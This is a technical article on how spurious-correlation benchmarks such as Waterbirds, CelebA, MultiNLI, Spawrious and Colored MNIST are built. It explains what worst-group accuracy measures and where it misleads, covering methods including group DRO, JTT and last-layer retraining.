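# Measuring robustness to spurious correlations: how benchmarks are built and what their scores show

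## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but may fail where the model is used. Training encourages a classifier to use any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a decision rule is called a shortcut. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, because the shortcut is nearly always right on test data that resemble the training data. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups, chosen so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer in at least one of them, and report worst-group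 accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, so the type of bird is the label. The background is an attribute, meaning an annotated property other than the label. The bird's appearance is the core feature, because it defines the label and stays predictive on any background. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, and the two groups with mismatched backgrounds are minority groups.

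| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only classifier | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| **Average accuracy** | | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | | | 50% | 85.4% |
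| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | 0% | 72.6% |

(Anyone who looks these counts up elsewhere may find them attached to the wrong birds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print them with the two bird types swapped, Kirichenko and colleagues make the same swap, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats it. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land, and *ExMap* (2024) agrees. The swap matters because it reverses which type of bird is rare.)

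### Three scores for one classifier

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting landbird on land and waterbird on water, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right (95.0%) on data with the same proportions as the training set. It is always right on two of the four groups and always wrong on the other two, so its accuracy is 50% when the groups count equally and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

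To write the scores down, let $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ be the probability that classifier $f$ predicts the correct label on an example from group $g$. With $m$ groups, and $\alpha_g$ the share of group $g$ in the data,

$$\text{average} = \sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \text{group-balanced} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the second of these "adjusted accuracy". *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate of any group and equals one minus the worst-group accuracy.

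The last column of the table comes from the slides for Liu and colleagues' conference talk, which give a network's accuracy on each group after standard training. The network gets nearly three quarters of the mismatched birds right, so it is clearly not classifying by background alone. But its accuracy drops by more than 20 points when the background changes, which the average of 97.3% does not show.

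Average accuracy on this dataset depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set spreads each type of bird equally over the two backgrounds, so a plain average over test images would give the background-only classifier 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which produces the 95.0% and the 97.3%. On data as skewed as the training set, exposing the shortcut requires splitting each label by background. Balanced accuracy, which averages over labels only, would miss it because the background-only classifier is right on 95.0% of both landbirds and waterbirds.

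### The worst group and the worst mixture

The worst-group score can also be interpreted in a second way, which provides the main theoretical argument for using it. Suppose the people who deploy a model do not know the proportions in which the groups will appear in use. A change in those proportions between training and use is called a subpopulation shift. Let $L_g(f)$ be the expected loss of the model $f$ on group $g$, and let the unknown proportions be weights $q_g \ge 0$ that sum to 1. The expected loss under those proportions is $\sum_g q_g L_g(f)$.

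A weighted average can't exceed the largest thing in it, so

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(f) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(f)$$

for every choice of weights. Putting all the weight on the worst group turns the inequality into an equality. Hence

$$\max_{q}\, \sum_g q_g L_g(f) \;=\; \max_g L_g(f),$$

and because the two sides are equal for every $f$, the classifier that minimizes one also minimizes the other. Training for the worst group is training for the worst possible mixture. Sagawa and colleagues reach the same result by noting that a linear program attains its optimum at a vertex, and here the vertices are the mixtures made of a single group.

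The argument also holds if we replace the loss with the error rate. The ordinary network in the table would therefore have an expected accuracy of at least 72.6% on any mixture of the four groups.

But the guarantee covers only changes in how often each group appears. It no longer applies if the waterbirds on land start to look different, or if a third kind of background appears. Sagawa and colleagues chose this restricted family of test distributions because guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training data can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to implausible worst cases.

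### Training methods

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is standard training, which chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples. It doesn't use attribute annotations, and it is the baseline in every comparison. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the examples in that average, so a model can misclassify them and still have a low average loss. An ERM model's worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on how the model is trained and selected. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from a ResNet-50 (a common image network) that they trained to convergence with default settings. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from the same architecture after trying 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and keeping the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choosing among trained models by a validation score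 is called model selection.

The other methods are mitigation methods, meaning procedures intended to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, applies the worst-group objective directly:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the network with each example's gradient scaled by its group's weight. This requires an attribute annotation for every training example. It also requires strong regularization, because a large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is close to zero in all groups there is no worst group left to work on. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where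 the label is blond hair and the attribute is gender, shows the effect. With default settings ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% on the worst group; with a much stronger penalty on large network weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

Resampling and reweighting are cruder than group DRO, which adjusts its group weights during training. Subsampling discards examples until every group or class is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each group or class appears equally often in expectation. Balancing classes requires only labels, but balancing groups also requires attributes. Group subsampling on Waterbirds leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues still got 89.1% worst-group accuracy that way, against 87.1% for group DRO, a difference well within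 the noise between runs. Fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO's changing ones. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems some set of fixed weights yields the group DRO solution, but they give a counterexample for non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute is the presence of negation words, their group reweighting reached 64.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reached 77.7%.

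Just Train Twice (JTT), proposed by Liu and colleagues, doesn't need attribute annotations on the training set. It first trains an ERM model for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times. The idea is that a briefly trained model will have learned little beyond the easy shortcut, so its mistakes should be concentrated in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, the second model reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy. JTT still needs attribute annotations on the validation set, because Liu and colleagues use worst-group error there to choose the length of the first stage and the value of $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$.

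Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the final linear layer of an ordinary ERM network. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work only if the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence that it has. A network they trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, but it scored 94% on birds against a plain grey background.

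### What the score stands for

Worst-group accuracy is a proxy for the property of interest, which is that the model doesn't rely on the shortcut. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use terms from the social sciences to distinguish a construct, a property that can't be observed directly, from its operationalization, the quantity that someone actually computes. Construct validity is the extent to which the operationalization captures the construct. In one of their examples, models meant to find the US patients with the greatest healthcare needs predicted future costs instead. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because they had different access to care, so the models ranked patients by access as well as by need.

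Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which researchers argue for with several kinds of evidence. One kind, discriminant validity, concerns whether a measurement also captures things it shouldn't. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) brought the idea to spurious correlation benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, so researchers need to validate worst-group accuracy on a particular dataset, such as Waterbirds, rather than worst-group accuracy in general.

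The worst-group score has a weakness in discriminant validity. It is the minimum accuracy across groups, so anything that lowers accuracy in a single group can lower the score, whether or not a shortcut is involved. If the group is small, chance alone can do this.

Wrong labels can also lower a group's measured accuracy. If 10% of the test labels in a group are wrong, a classifier that identifies every bird in it correctly scores 90% there. Waterbirds has some labelling problems. *MaskTune* (2022) points out images labelled "landbird" that contain both kinds of bird, and provides a corrected version of the dataset. CelebA's errors are also unevenly spread. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) estimates that one value of the grey-hair annotation is wrong 3.78% of the time and the other 17.00%. Since groups are built from such annotations, some can have far more label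 noise than others. Noise in the training labels also causes problems, at least for group DRO. When *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) flipped 20% of one group's training labels in a simple simulation, that group always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained on it alone.

A group can also be harder, meaning that even the best available classifier makes more mistakes on it. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of what goes wrong. In one group of numbers, every number is 0.1. In the other, each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single guess for both groups, under squared loss.

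| Guess | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group criterion selects 0.6, which is far off for the first group and only slightly better for the second. But 0.25 of the loss in the second group comes from coin flips, and no guess could remove it. Agarwal and Zhang propose comparing regret instead, meaning the loss in a group minus the lowest loss that any available choice achieves there. By that criterion, 0.3 is much better. They don't claim that regret is always better, and give another example in which it selects a model with a loss of 0.9 in one group over an alternative whose worst loss is just above 0.5. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) takes a related approach, adjusting each distribution's loss by a constant to allow for its difficulty. Choosing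 those constants amounts to deciding which outcomes are acceptable.

Then there is class imbalance. Landbirds make up 76.8% of the Waterbirds training set. A classifier that answers "landbird" to everything makes no use of the background, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%, exactly the same as that of the background-only classifier. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects by factoring the probability of a label given an image with core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attribute $a$:

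$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The spurious correlation enters through the middle factor and class imbalance through the last. For a waterbird on land both point the wrong way: among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1. For a landbird on water they partly cancel, and the odds against the correct answer are under 6 to 1. (The ordinary network in the first table scores about the same on both groups, so the core feature must be doing a lot of work.)

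Part of a method's success can also come from correcting class imbalance. By Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the examples that JTT's first stage selects on Waterbirds are waterbirds on water, where the background is no obstacle. JTT is therefore largely upweighting the rare class. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) tested class balancing more directly by retraining the last layer without group annotations. Averaged over four datasets, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy with class balancing and 76% without it.

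*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) concludes that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy while the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations, so a good score can also be misleading.

Removing the shortcut from the test images can show how much of a low score is due to it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with their grey backgrounds. A network trained on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones, so removing the background recovered about 20 of the 26 points by which the network fell short of 100%. Most of the other six probably have nothing to do with the background, since even a network trained only on grey images reached no more than 95.5% on them. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between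 average and worst-group accuracy on grey images to class imbalance.

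## How the test sets are built

Every image in Waterbirds is a collage, so researchers can choose which bird goes on which background and change one without changing the other. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, put the birds on grey backgrounds. Most datasets in this field were adapted from existing material, such as celebrity portraits or internet comments, and researchers can only sort those examples into groups and count them. This difference matters when explaining a low worst-group score.

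### Pasted and generated images

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, each with a species name and a mask marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes. Sagawa and colleagues labelled each species as either a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds are the seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and what they call waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird. They cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto an image of an ocean, a natural lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. They kept CUB's division into training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation.

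Pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds makes the groups in Waterbirds comparable. In ordinary photographs, ducks on land might be further from the camera than ducks on water, or belong to different species, and either difference could lower a classifier's accuracy. In Waterbirds, both groups of waterbirds are drawn from the same pool of cut-outs, so apart from chance they differ only in their backgrounds. If accuracy drops from one group to the other, the background is responsible.

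The ordinary network in the first table was less accurate for landbirds on water and for waterbirds on land. A shortcut, in this case a learned association between background and label, can explain both drops. Camouflage can't easily do so, because if a bamboo forest simply hid birds better than an ocean does, landbirds would also be harder to classify on land than on water.

UrbanCars uses the same technique with two shortcuts at once. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, describe images made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The background is urban or country, and so is the second object (a traffic light or a cow, say). With a label set $\mathcal{Y}$ and $M$ attributes $A_1, \dots, A_M$, the number of groups is

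$$K = |\mathcal{Y}| \cdot \prod_{m=1}^{M} |A_m|,$$

which here is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. Comparing two groups that differ only in the background isolates the background, and the same goes for the object. This is useful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. A dataset with a single annotated attribute can't reveal that.

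The hardest group shrinks quickly as spurious attributes are added. If two attributes each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, only 0.25% of examples contradict the label on both. That would be about three of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set.

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion instead of pasting them together. The classes are four dog breeds, and the attribute is one of six backgrounds. They filled in a prompt template with a breed, a location, a fur colour, a pose and a time of day. A captioning model then described each image, and they kept only those whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images, divided among six tasks.

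Three of the tasks use one-to-one correlations. In the easiest, most training images show bulldogs in the desert, dachshunds in the jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. These pairings hold for 97% of the images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a beach, whatever the breed. The two percentages differ by design, because some methods look for correlations that vary between parts of the training data. In the test set, every bulldog is on dirt, every dachshund in snow, every labrador in the desert and every corgi in the jungle, so a classifier that used only the background would get every image wrong.

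The other three tasks use many-to-many correlations. For example, in training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear against dirt and jungle backgrounds, while labradors and corgis appear against snow and beach. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background only narrows the answer to two breeds, so a classifier that relied on it alone would score about 50% in training and 0% in testing. The training data has no exceptions to these correlations, so methods that upweight minority examples have none to upweight.

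Because every test image contradicts the training correlation, Lynch and colleagues report plain test accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. All the methods they tested reached 98–99% on new images resembling the training data. On the shifted test sets, an ERM-trained ResNet-50 scored between 71.3% and 77.5% on the one-to-one tasks and between 53.1% and 83.8% on the many-to-many tasks. With four classes, the types of error are also informative. In the hardest one-to-one task, the test dachshunds stand in snow, as the labradors did in training, and the most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador. Class imbalance can't explain this, because every breed has the same number of images.

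Lynch and colleagues chose the splits for each difficulty level by how well an ERM classifier did on them, partly through a random search over 20 combinations. They offer no theory of why some combinations are harder than others, and the ranking can change with the network. A ResNet-18 scored 51.4% on the "medium" many-to-many task and 47.0% on the "hard" one, but a ResNet-50 scored 53.1% on medium and 58.7% on hard. Choosing splits because ERM fails on them also probably biases the comparison slightly against ERM, since other methods may fail on different splits.

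### Groups added to existing datasets

Sagawa and colleagues picked hair colour and gender from CelebA's many existing annotations, and their code lets users replace gender with another attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Hair colour is not randomly assigned in these images, so blond men may differ from blond women in ways other than gender. If the men tend to have shorter hair, for example, a classifier has less hair to judge and could do worse on them even if it ignored gender. The dataset provides no way to tell whether a lower score on blond men comes from hair length or from a gender shortcut.

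For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues assigned the attribute by word search. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. An example counts as containing negation if the hypothesis includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The list omits "not" and "didn't", so many negated sentences end up in the groups without negation. The official test labels are accessible only through an online leaderboard, which doesn't give accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it at random into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

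In CivilComments, the label is whether an internet comment is toxic, and the attribute is which of eight identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White. The coarser of the two versions in use records only whether a comment mentions any of these identities, which gives four groups and 269,038 training comments. Yang and colleagues separate the eight identities, which gives 16 groups and 148,304 training examples. That is more than the 108,121 training comments in the coarse version that mention an identity, so the finer version probably counts a comment once for each identity it mentions.

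The counts in each group show how far the attribute alone would take a classifier on the training data.

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | Best guess from the attribute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments, four groups | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds differs from the other datasets in that a model could nearly do the task from the background alone. In CelebA, knowing a person's gender doesn't change the best guess about whether they are blond, because most of the women aren't blond either. But 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so gender can still help a model decide close cases. In MultiNLI, the four negation words appear in only 7% of the training examples, but 76% of those examples are contradictions. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are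 toxic, against 8% of the rest.

Yang and colleagues measure the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA and 0.25 for MultiNLI. They list spurious correlation as a feature of only four of the 12 datasets in their benchmark, and these four do not include MultiNLI or CivilComments.

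In some chest X-ray test sets, researchers chose the groups because the annotations were available. For CheXpert, from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, Yang and colleagues predict whether an X-ray shows any illness and group patients by race and gender. In CheXpert, those attributes are almost unrelated to the label (Cramér's V is 0.03), yet ERM scores only 41.7% on the worst group. Reweighting the classes, without using the attributes, raises that to 73.7%, so most of the problem was class imbalance. The worst-group score is a reasonable measure of whether a model serves some patients worse than others, but a weak test for shortcuts.

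Yang and colleagues also include CXRMultisite, which deliberately creates a correlation by combining the two sources. About 90% of the pneumonia patients come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, so the hospital is the spurious attribute. But about 98.5% of the training images are of healthy patients. By these proportions, healthy patients outnumber pneumonia patients roughly seven to one even within the MIMIC-CXR images, so class imbalance again complicates the test.

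### Images sorted by context

MetaShift is a method for building datasets from Visual Genome, a collection of images with crowdsourced annotations of their contents. In the version Yang and colleagues use, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the cats are more often indoors and the dogs more often outdoors. The images are real photographs rather than collages. But a dog may be lying down indoors and running outdoors, so the dataset again can't separate the effects of setting and pose.

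NICO++ consists of photographs sorted by context. Yang and colleagues use 60 classes in six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water), for 360 combinations. They removed from the training set every combination with fewer than 75 images, so some combinations appear only in validation and testing. For these, a model must recognize a familiar object in a context where it never saw that object during training. The test need not involve any particular shortcut.

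The ImageNet backgrounds dataset uses nine broad classes. Models train on ordinary photographs, and the test images show the same kinds of object with backgrounds taken at random from other photographs. The backgrounds aren't labelled, so the images can't be grouped by background, and the worst-group score is the accuracy on the worst class.

The following figures all come from Yang and colleagues. The ERM scores are averages over three runs, with hyperparameters chosen without any attribute labels.

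| Dataset | Training / validation / test examples | Groups | Smallest training group | Source of the attribute | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 / 1,199 / 5,794 | 4 | 56 (1.2%) | Set by the makers when pasting | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 162,770 / 19,867 / 19,962 | 4 | 1,387 (0.9%) | Annotation supplied with the faces | 57.6% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 / 82,462 / 123,712 | 6 | 1,521 (0.7%) | Search for four words | 66.4% |
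| CivilComments | 148,304 / 24,278 / 71,854 | 16 | 1,003 (0.7%) | Identity labels supplied with the comments | 63.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 303,591 / 17,859 / 35,717 | 12 | 7,846 (2.6%) | Patient's race and gender | 68.6% |
| CheXpert | 167,093 / 22,280 / 33,419 | 12 | 506 (0.3%) | Patient's race and gender | 41.7% |
| CXRMultisite | 338,134 / 19,891 / 39,781 | 4 | 574 (0.2%) | Hospital the image came from | 50.1% |
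| MetaShift | 2,276 / 349 / 874 | 4 | 196 (8.6%) | Visual Genome annotations | 82.1% |
| NICO++ | 62,657 / 8,726 / 17,483 | 360 | 0 | Context labels supplied with the images | 35.0% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 183,006 / 7,200 / 4,050 | 9 classes | none defined | No attribute | 76.8% |

The 35.0% for NICO++ is the lowest score in the table, and it comes from very few images. Yang and colleagues intended each combination to have 50 test images, but the worst group must have fewer. Two of the methods they tried scored 33.3% in all three runs, and another scored 25.0% in all three. Neither score is possible with 50 images, because accuracy would have to be a multiple of 2%.

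The same benchmark name can refer to different tasks in different papers. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) also reports results on "NICO++", but its task has two classes, fox and wolf. The training images show both animals on grass, outdoors, on rock and by water, and all the test images show autumn scenes or dim light. ERM gets 74.9% on the worst group, more than double the figure in the table. Animal and context are fairly weakly correlated in the training data, where guessing the more common animal in each context would be right 63% of the time and always guessing wolf would be right 55% of the time. None of the four training contexts appears in the test set, so the task mainly measures whether a model generalizes to new surroundings.

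Their version of MetaShift also differs. All the training cats are on sofas or beds and all the training dogs are with benches or bikes, so the setting perfectly predicts the label. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all photographed with a shelf. With only one test group per class, worst-group accuracy is again the same as worst-class accuracy. ERM scores 61.3% on this version and 82.1% on the one Yang and colleagues use. A reader comparing the two papers might attribute the 21-point difference to better training rather than to the different versions of the dataset.

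### Edited text

Just as a researcher can swap the background of an image, they can rewrite one sentence in a pair and leave the other unchanged. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) does this with SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MultiNLI whose premises are image captions. The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often produced a contradiction by negating the caption. As a result, every training hypothesis that contains "nobody is" contradicts its premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 61.6% right, though without the premise it should do no better than chance, which is about 33%.

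To find phrases like this, Román Jaimes scores each two-word phrase $w$ against each label $l$ by

$$\log\big(\mathrm{count}(w,l)\big) \cdot \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The first factor gives extra weight to common phrases. The second is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the logarithm keeps "in the" from ranking first just because it is common.

A language model then edits the premise as little as possible to change the label, leaving the hypothesis the same. For example, if the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", moving the boys' trampoline indoors in the premise changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Two language models must approve each edit, but one of them also wrote the edits, which weakens the check somewhat. The resulting validation set has 468 original examples and an edited version of each. Each suspicious phrase now occurs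 equally often with two different labels, so the share of "nobody is" examples that are contradictions falls from 100% to 50%.

The edits also change the class balance. Entailments and contradictions swap labels, neutral examples become one or the other, and nothing becomes neutral. If a third of the originals are neutral, neutral examples make up a sixth of the combined set of originals and edits, and the other two labels make up about 41.7% each. This may have created a new shortcut, because edited premises never have a neutral label and a model fine-tuned on these pairs could learn to recognize the editing.

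An ordinary model that scored 89.4% on the original SNLI validation data scored 81.6% on this set. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was only 63.5%. Román Jaimes puts more weight on consistency and takes the gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign of fragile reasoning. But most of that gap would appear even if the errors fell at random, because a model that got each answer right 81.6% of the time would get both right in 66.6% of pairs.

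The hypothesis-only classifier receives the same hypothesis for both members of a pair and gives the same answer, so it can't be right on both. Its consistency is therefore always zero, and its accuracy, measured at 49.3%, can't exceed 50%.

### What the validation set gives away

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set as well as in the test set. The counts for all three splits are in Yadav and colleagues. (They give 1,018 training waterbirds on water where others give 1,057, which doesn't fit the usual total of 4,795, so the table below uses 1,057.)

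| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

This is sensible for the test set because it gives the rare groups enough images for a usable estimate. It is harder to defend for the validation set, because in practice people normally create one by holding back part of the training data. The validation set contains 599 birds on mismatched backgrounds, while the training set, which is four times as large, contains 240. With the training proportions, about 13 of the 266 validation waterbirds would be on land, so one image would change that group's accuracy by nearly eight points.

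Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced the Waterbirds validation set to compare training methods under stable hyperparameters. They expected tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier. They could not do the same for CelebA because they could not create more photos of blond men, so they kept its official split.

The balanced backgrounds help reveal a model's reliance on the background even when a researcher hides the attribute labels. On data with the training proportions, accuracy by class doesn't reveal a classifier that uses only the background, but on the Waterbirds validation set that classifier gets only 50% of each class right. Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy therefore penalizes the shortcut without using attribute labels. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group test accuracy. The rule's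 worst-group accuracy was 0.8 points lower on Waterbirds and 5.0 points lower on CelebA. The smaller gap on Waterbirds is what one would expect from its balanced backgrounds, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

The effect should be larger for a method that trains on the validation set, as DFR does. Yang and colleagues also tested classifier retraining, which, much like DFR, freezes the network and refits the last layer, but uses class-balanced samples of the training data. With attributes hidden from both methods, DFR reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and classifier retraining reached 76.3%. On CelebA, they reached 73.7% and 69.6%. Much of DFR's lead on Waterbirds therefore probably comes from minority images in the validation set, which classifier retraining does not train on.

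In the versions of MetaShift and NICO++ that Yadav and colleagues use, the validation images come from the same unseen contexts as the test images, so tuning on them uses information about the test contexts. Lynch and colleagues select models on held-out training data, where the spurious correlation still holds. This is closer to what a practitioner could do, and it makes the test harder.

### Errors in the images and labels

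Pasting birds onto new backgrounds leaves visible edges in every Waterbirds image, so the edges alone don't reveal the label. Imperfect masks could be a more serious problem. Most of the original photographs of ducks presumably show water. If a mask includes a thin rim of that water, the rim is pasted onto the new background with the duck and still predicts the label in all four groups. A model could rely on the rim and appear robust. Sagawa and colleagues describe no check for this.

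Backgrounds can also contain birds. *MaskTune* notes images with one label but two kinds of bird, and some of these probably arose this way. The labels depend on a list of waterbird names, so a kingfisher counts as a landbird because it isn't on the list, even though it lives beside water. Anyone rebuilding the dataset needs to match whole words, because "Eastern" contains "tern" and a simple text search would label an Eastern towhee as a waterbird.

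The images in Spawrious can also show the wrong breed of dog. The breed is the label, but a caption that mentions a dog confirms only that there is a dog in the picture.

Many of the attributes in CelebA are matters of judgement, such as "oval face", and the border between dark blond and light brown isn't much clearer. Sagawa and colleagues call the classes "blond" and "dark", but the "dark" class contains everyone not marked as blond, including people who are bald or have red or grey hair.

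Even rare labelling errors can make up a large share of the smallest group when they come from a much larger one. The training set has 66,874 men labelled as not blond and 1,387 labelled as blond. If annotators wrongly marked just 0.2% of the non-blond men as blond, about 134 of the images labelled as blond men would be wrong, nearly a tenth of the group. At the same error rate in the test set, a classifier that judged every man's hair correctly would score only about 90% on the blond men.

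## Theory: when a test set can expose a shortcut

A test set can differ a lot from the training data and still reward a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition after diagnosing it, but a model learned to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung. Suppose researchers test that model at a second hospital. The patients and X-ray machines are different, but doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the shortcut still works and the model scores well. To expose the shortcut, the test set needs patients with a collapsed lung who don't have a tube yet.

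So a test set can expose a shortcut only if the association between the attribute and the label weakens or reverses enough, from training to test, that using the attribute lowers accuracy. In simple cases, one can calculate how much it must change.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Colored MNIST adds colour to them as a spurious attribute. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* gives the recipe, which comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The recipe then flips a random 25% of these labels and colours each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the resulting label at a chosen rate. The usual version has two training environments (datasets with slightly different distributions), with agreement rates of 90%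 and 80%, and a test environment with a rate of 10%.

| Classifier | Training, 90% | Training, 80% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect digit reader | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The flipped labels limit even a perfect digit reader to 75% accuracy, which makes colour the better predictor in training. When the two features point to different labels, colour favours its label by 85 to 15 on the pooled training data, while the digit favours its own by only 75 to 25. The best guess is therefore always the colour's label, so a model that learns only colour has solved the training problem correctly, and using the digit as well can't improve its training accuracy.

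If the agreement rate at test is $p$, the colour-only classifier scores $p$ and the digit reader still scores 75%, so the digit reader scores higher only if $p$ is below 75%. With $p = 78\%$, the correlation would be weaker than in either training environment, but the colour-only classifier would still score higher.

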